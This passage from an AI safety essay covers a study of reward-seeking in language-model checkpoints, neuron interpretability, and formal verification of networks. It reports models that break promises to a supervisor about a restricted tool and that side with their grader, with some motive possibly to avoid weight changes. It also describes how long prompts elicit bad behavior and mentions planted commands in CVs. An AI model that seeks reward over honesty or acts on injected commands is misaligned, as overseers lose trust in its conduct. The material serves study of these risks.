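Changing one belief wasn't enough to identify a model's goal. If a model learns that graders like a certain style of code and starts to write that way, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made this kind of inference. It read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore taught one copy of each model that the grader wanted one thing and another party wanted the opposite,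 and taught a second copy the reverse.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool it needs to finish its coding task. The upper rows of the table show what three kinds of model would do, and the lower rows show how often two checkpoints broke the promise.

| | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task done | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty |
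|---|---|---|
| Follows the developers | Breaks the promise | Keeps it |
| Follows the grader | Keeps the promise | Breaks it |
| Honest whatever anyone wants | Keeps the promise | Keeps it |
| Early checkpoint | 24% | 40% |
| Late checkpoint | 9% | 87% |

The late checkpoint behaved much like a model that follows its grader. The gap between its two copies was 78 percentage points, compared with 16 for the early checkpoint. In tests of harmless coding style choices, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, while the gaps between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little.

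This method separates belief from goal the way Anscombe separated the two lists, by creating a mismatch and seeing what changes in response. If the two copies share a goal and differ only in their beliefs, we can infer the goal from the direction in which their behavior differs. The mouse's behavior in walking past the cheese was ambiguous because the researchers couldn't tell whether they had changed its belief or its goal.

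This inference assumes that the documents changed the model's beliefs but not its goals. Højmark and colleagues' documents describe what each party rewards and never how an AI responds, so the model couldn't simply copy the behavior. Their method also gave the right answer on three models they had trained to please a known party. They still can't rule out an overlooked difference between the two sides' documents. Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-planner also remains possible in principle, since a model that aims to avoid reward but perversely pursues it would produce the same numbers. But that model would also break the same promises, so a developer loses nothing by ignoring the possibility.

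The researchers limit their claim to the kinds of task they tested and to checkpoints that had received no safety training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, their summary for OpenAI's website, adds that the test can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues more generally that several motives resemble reward-seeking, are at least as plausible, and carry different risks. A model with any of these motives might side with the grader in these tests but behave differently without a grader.

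The experiment supports one part of the pessimists' case better than their own argument does. Even if developers could fix a model's goal, its behavior would still depend on its beliefs. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. That figure could fall sharply if the model learned something new about the grader, even if its goal stayed the same.

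### Neurons with one job

Checking a network's goal by looking inside it would be easier if its parts had clear functions, but for years most researchers thought they didn't. A neuron here means a single unit in the feedforward part of a layer. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. If so, knowing what a neuron responds to reveals little about what it does. Many researchers turned to training second networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts in the first.

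Nick Cammarata of Goodfire helped find the early examples of superposition and now thinks they were misread. The car-and-cat neuron responded to a V shape that cars and cats share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the numbers depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which contains neither string.

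Other groups have found similar evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already reported that a description of a model's computations in terms of its neurons can need as few active parts as one based on sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires on two unrelated subjects but adds the name "John" in both, for John the Evangelist and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

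They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Ramsey and colleagues argued that a network contains no identifiable beliefs because it stores its knowledge in a distributed way. The finding bears on their argument because knowledge can be distributed and still be readable.

Skeptics think that Cammarata's essay promises too much. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. The two percentages conflict less than they seem to, because one is about what single neurons do and the other is about what all of them compute together. That joint computation uses many neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues,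 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, predictable units that can be summarized briefly. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the paper's sparsity figures come from a single model, and reports measurements of 23 others. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. The share was 21.5% for the largest Gemma 3 model and 37.9% for the smallest, but the largest still needed about 20 times as many neurons.

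Goals raise a further difficulty, because knowing what a neuron represents does not show whether the model aims at it. A neuron for the *Titanic* or for the name "John" has a subject but no direction of fit. Finding neurons that respond to honesty would show that a model represents honesty, but a model can do that without aiming to be honest, for example when it writes a novel about a liar. To show that the model aims at honesty, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the model's choices change with it. Højmark and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind on Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its behavior shifted and it earned less reward in training.

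Examining neurons can already help with audits, even without a complete theory of goals. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and the comparison helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had hidden in the models.

### An incomplete list of aims

If researchers change a representation in a model and the model then pursues something else, they have found a goal or part of one. They may not have found all of the model's goals, and nobody has shown that they have for any large language model. Even the maze network, which was small and only navigated mazes, had two aims and represented one of them in several places. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so if 2% to 4% of the poles are unexplained, roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles remain. They may all be trivial, but the percentage can't establish that. Even correct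 labels for all of them wouldn't show what they do in combination, and the danger in Soares's lab AI comes from a combination of harmless parts.

Researchers don't seem close to a complete list of a model's goals. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from its long-term program of fully understanding neural networks to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team now puts much of its effort into catching misaligned behavior as it happens and tracing its causes afterwards, neither of which requires a complete list of goals.

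A goal that an auditor has found may also change later, because an audit covers one set of weights and further training produces another. The two o3 checkpoints came from a single training run, and an auditor who had examined only the early one would have reported a modest preference for the grader. Further training made that preference strong, with no change to the network's architecture.

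## Proving properties of one trained network

In the broadest version of the argument, nobody can prove anything about how a trained network will behave. A programmer can read the rules in an ordinary program and reason about what they do, but a trained network has no such rules, only weights that make little sense to a reader.

The counting networks of Lee and colleagues are a counterexample, but they had so few possible inputs that researchers could test every one. Researchers have also proved properties of networks with far too many inputs to test individually, although a well-known theorem about computer programs can seem to rule this out.

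### A program that contradicts its verifier

According to Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no general method can decide for every program whether it has a given nontrivial behavioral property. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't.

Suppose someone claims to have a verifier that reads any program and correctly answers "safe" or "unsafe". A critic can write a program that runs the verifier on the program's own code. The program does something unsafe if the answer is "safe" and stops without doing anything if the answer is "unsafe", so the verifier is wrong either way. The argument resembles the diagonal proof that every model must hallucinate.

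Rice's theorem is about all programs together, so it doesn't rule out proving a property of one program. We can prove, for instance, that a program that only prints 0 never prints 1. A verifier can also avoid the contradiction by sometimes answering "don't know". Some writers nonetheless take results like this to be about powerful AI in particular. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from theorems by Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways.

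The title of a more recent paper, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), describes the scope of the limit accurately. A developer only needs to certify the program it is selling, not every safe program. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a limit that applies to any sound proof system, regardless of computing time. Limits of this kind imply that some true statements can't be proved, but not that the statement a particular developer cares about is one of them.

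### Machines that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They argue that developers can still build provably aligned AIs by combining components with proven properties in ways that preserve those properties.

They also point out that a network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If its input has L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a computer could in principle check the output for each. The question is then decidable, though checking every input usually takes far too much computation. An agent that calls a model in a loop might run forever, but limiting the number of steps makes the question decidable again.

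The contradictory program is not a problem here, because it has to contain the verifier, and a small network can't run a large verifier inside itself. The 2024 draft of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* notes that such a program must be at least as large as the verifier.

"Resolve" in the published title is too strong. If a system is guaranteed to halt, a question that no method can answer in general becomes one that a method could answer given enough time, but that time may be longer than the age of the universe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) finds that checking the safety of a fixed finite system is decidable but intractable in the worst case. Melo and colleagues also conclude that alignment should come from the architecture rather than from checks on an arbitrary finished model. Rice's theorem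 doesn't require this approach, since a check can succeed on a particular finished network, as one did for a system that advises aircraft.

### Forty-five networks that advise aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version looked up each recommended maneuver in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for some aircraft hardware. Engineers tried replacing the table with 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

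Each network has about 13,000 weights and 300 ReLU units, each of which outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network receives five numbers that describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advisory with the lowest score is selected. The architecture does not mark any advisory as safe or dangerous.

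Testers had run an earlier version of the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a good record in simulations can't exclude a bad answer somewhere between the tested cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, therefore wrote a program to prove properties of the networks over whole ranges of inputs. They tested ten properties, including these:

| Situation and required behavior | Result | Total time |
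|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft far away and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 4.6 days |
| Other aircraft straight ahead and approaching: never advise "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 7.8 hours |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: advise "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested | 5.4 hours |
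| Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | Unfinished for the one network tested | – |
| Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left": advise that again or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample found in the one network tested | 11.1 hours |

The method works because a ReLU unit has only two states, on and off. Take a tiny network with one input and two units:

> y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

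Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. There are infinitely many such inputs, but we only need to check three cases. If x is positive, the first unit is on and the second is off, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the states are reversed and y = −x, which is also at most 1. If x is zero, so is y.

A network with 300 units could have up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It searches for a counterexample by starting with a guess and adjusting it to fix the conditions it violates. It splits a unit's two states into separate cases only after several adjustments have failed, and it drops cases it can show to be impossible. Checking the property about approaching aircraft took 52,080 of these splits across the 42 networks.

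The proof doesn't require anyone to understand the network. It also doesn't explain why the network gives good advice, but a guarantee doesn't require that explanation. The linking premise here, that a proof about behavior needs readable rules, is false because the weights exactly describe what the network computes.

These proofs do not establish that a flight will be safe, for two reasons. First, Reluplex rounded its numbers to save time, and Katz and colleagues say that their checks on rounding error increase confidence but do not guarantee correctness. Second, the properties concern only the advice given at one moment, so proving that aircraft that follow the advice never collide would also require a model of how they move.

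### From 13,000 weights to 138 million

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, by showing how to turn any instance of a known NP-hard problem into a question about a ReLU network. Unless P equals NP, every exact method will take impractically long on some large networks. This result does not rule out substantial progress on the networks people use.

Most of the best current verifiers track ranges instead of exact values. In the tiny network, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1 when x is between −1 and 1, so the verifier calculates that y is between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove that y is at most 1. The verifier then splits the problem at x = 0. On each side, one unit is always off, so the range for y shrinks to between 0 and 1, which completes the proof.

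*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verification tools settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the tool that placed second overall, in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

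The largest network in the competition, from a 2022 benchmark, was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winner's total score implies that it settled at least some of the 18 questions about this network. But these questions are much narrower than those about the aircraft. Each is about whether a slight change to a particular photograph, in some cases to a single pixel, can change the label.

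Size is only a rough guide to difficulty. One benchmark draws on six image networks built to be robust. Its author ran the winning tool on 60,000 questions about them, with 1,000 seconds for each, and about 5% remained unsettled. Verifiers can also be wrong. One tool in the competition gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the organizers want future entrants to supply proofs that another program can check.

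Language models are harder to verify. The competition's two vision transformers have only two or three layers, because their designers had to keep them small enough to verify. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verified properties of individual parts of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and explain that such verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. Sometimes the desired property is also false. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of their cases, so no verifier can prove that such replacements never change its prediction.

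*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further and checks the next-token predictions of all of GPT-2 under tiny changes to its input. Its calculated bounds were sometimes wrong until the researchers doubled a safety margin. After that, none of 150 checks on GPT-2 failed, but the researchers chose the margin by trial, so these results measure how reliable the bounds are without guaranteeing that they are correct.

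A guarantee about a single prompt is easier to get. *BEAVER* (2025) builds a tree of a model's possible answers and adds up their probabilities. Suppose the recruiter's model has to answer with a whole number from 0 to 100. If BEAVER has found complete answers that obey this rule with a total probability of 97%, and ones that break it with a total of 1%, the remaining 2% belongs to answers it has not finished exploring. The model therefore breaks the rule on that prompt with a probability between 1% and 3%, and more computation narrows the range. These bounds don't apply to a prompt with a different CV.

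*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs must, in the worst case, try every input in the range. Reluplex avoids this by using the network's weights.

### Certifying a network by adding noise

Randomized smoothing provides a guarantee for a network of any size without analyzing its weights. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use it to protect image classifiers against small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture. It works as follows:

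1. The software makes many copies of a photograph and adds random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, with standard deviation s.
2. The network labels each copy. Suppose it labels 90% of them "cat" and 10% "dog".
3. The software returns the most common label, "cat".

Cohen and colleagues prove that this final label stays the same for every picture within a distance R of the original:

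> R = (s/2)(Q(p₁) − Q(p₂))

Here p₁ is the probability of the most common label and p₂ that of the runner-up. Q is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Q(0.5) is 0, Q(0.9) is about 1.28 and Q(0.1) is about −1.28. With s = 0.5:

> R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. An attacker limited to a distance of 0.64 could change each of 1,000 pixels by about 5 of the usual 255 brightness levels.

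The proof is based on the worst network that fits the observed probabilities. Changing the photograph by a distance d shifts the cloud of noisy copies by d. The share of copies classified as cats falls fastest if a flat boundary separates cats from dogs and the attacker moves the photograph straight towards it. In this worst case, the share drops from 90% to 61% at d = 0.5 and reaches 50% at d = 0.64.

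The theorem holds for any network, however opaque its weights. The software has to estimate p₁ by sampling, which leaves a small chance of error that more samples can reduce. Unlike a clean test on random CVs, this sampling protects against an attacker, because the theorem extends the result to every nearby picture the attacker might choose.

On ImageNet, a test with 1,000 kinds of object, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of pictures at a distance of 0.5, but only 12% at a distance of 3. Noise also lowers accuracy. The network used for the first figure labelled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the one used for the second labelled 44% correctly. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that later researchers improved the training and tried other kinds of noise, though some found limits to the method.

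A guarantee about pictures close to a given one is of little use to the recruiter, because applicants can write whatever they like. A CV with a planted command doesn't have to be close to a harmless one in any sense the theorem uses.

### Writing down what to prove

A verifier needs a formal specification, a mathematical statement of the behavior to be guaranteed. For the approaching aircraft, Katz and colleagues specified a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a direction within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and ranges for heading and speed. "The score is a whole number from 0 to 100" is just as easy to state formally. Nobody has such a formula for "harmless" or "honest". Melo and colleagues assume a function that judges whether each output is acceptable, and they acknowledge that defining it is the main practical difficulty.

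Even the aircraft specifications needed correction. One property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers later decided the behavior was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

Language makes this harder. The safeNLP benchmark in the 2026 competition concerns small classifiers that should recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. To specify "every way of asking this question", its designers generated rewordings of a sentence, converted each into a list of 30 numbers, and found the smallest box containing them all. A verifier can prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But a user may ask the question in a way that falls outside the box, and some points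 inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

Using a language model to write the specification doesn't yet solve the problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that automatic translations of ordinary language into formal rules usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning. A proof based on such a rule could give false assurance.

### Behavior that training leaves possible

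Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, if a behavior still has a probability above zero after training, some prompt can make the model likely to show it.

They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part, whose initial weight may be tiny. A prompt that fits the ill-behaved part better increases that part's share of the mixture. If each sentence of a prompt were twice as likely under the ill-behaved part as under the well-behaved part, 20 sentences would multiply the ill-behaved part's odds by about a million.

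The theorem requires an ill-behaved part that has a fixed weight, stays ill-behaved, and remains distinguishable from the rest however long the text becomes, so a nonzero probability of bad behaviour isn't enough by itself. Suppose a model makes a rude remark in one sentence out of a million, at random and regardless of what came before. No prompt can make it ruder. The theorem doesn't apply to this model, because the weight of a part that is rude in every sentence shrinks towards zero as the text grows.

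Whether a real model meets the theorem's conditions is an empirical question. Wolf and colleagues found support for some of them in Meta's Llama models, and people do get chatbots to misbehave by asking them to play a harmful character. But the prompt that the theorem guarantees exists may be longer than a model's context window. The theorem also applies only to the model, not to a system with software that filters the model's output.

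### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proof to become the standard for dangerous AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

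The paper compares AI with critical infrastructure, which society already holds to high safety standards. Some AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous, so the paper argues that above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe instead of leaving others to find the faults. The results from July to September on planted commands support this part of the argument, since thousands of failed attacks on Claude Opus 5 were a poor guide to what a stronger attacker would achieve.

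Progress in AI also strengthens the case. *Affirmative safety* (2024) points out that people can check a formal argument even if it is too complicated for them to understand. Finding such arguments used to take rare human skill, but AI systems now write Lean proofs of new theorems and help build verifiers such as Vibecheck.

The strongest objection is that a better prover doesn't supply the other two components, a definition of harm and an accurate world model. A proof is only as reliable as the world model it uses. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research priority but acknowledges that sound models of an AI's effects are still hard to construct. For example, an assistant's advice affects the world through what people do with it, and nobody has a mathematical model of that with proven accuracy.

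A narrower version avoids some of these problems. The Singapore document describes having an AI turn part of what it has learned into ordinary code that a verifier can check. It gives the analogy of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognizes their mother the way they do. An AI could write software that steers a rocket or controls access to a company's files, and prove it correct. But much of what people want from a language model, such as judging whether a candidate suits a job, is more like the task the physicist could not program.
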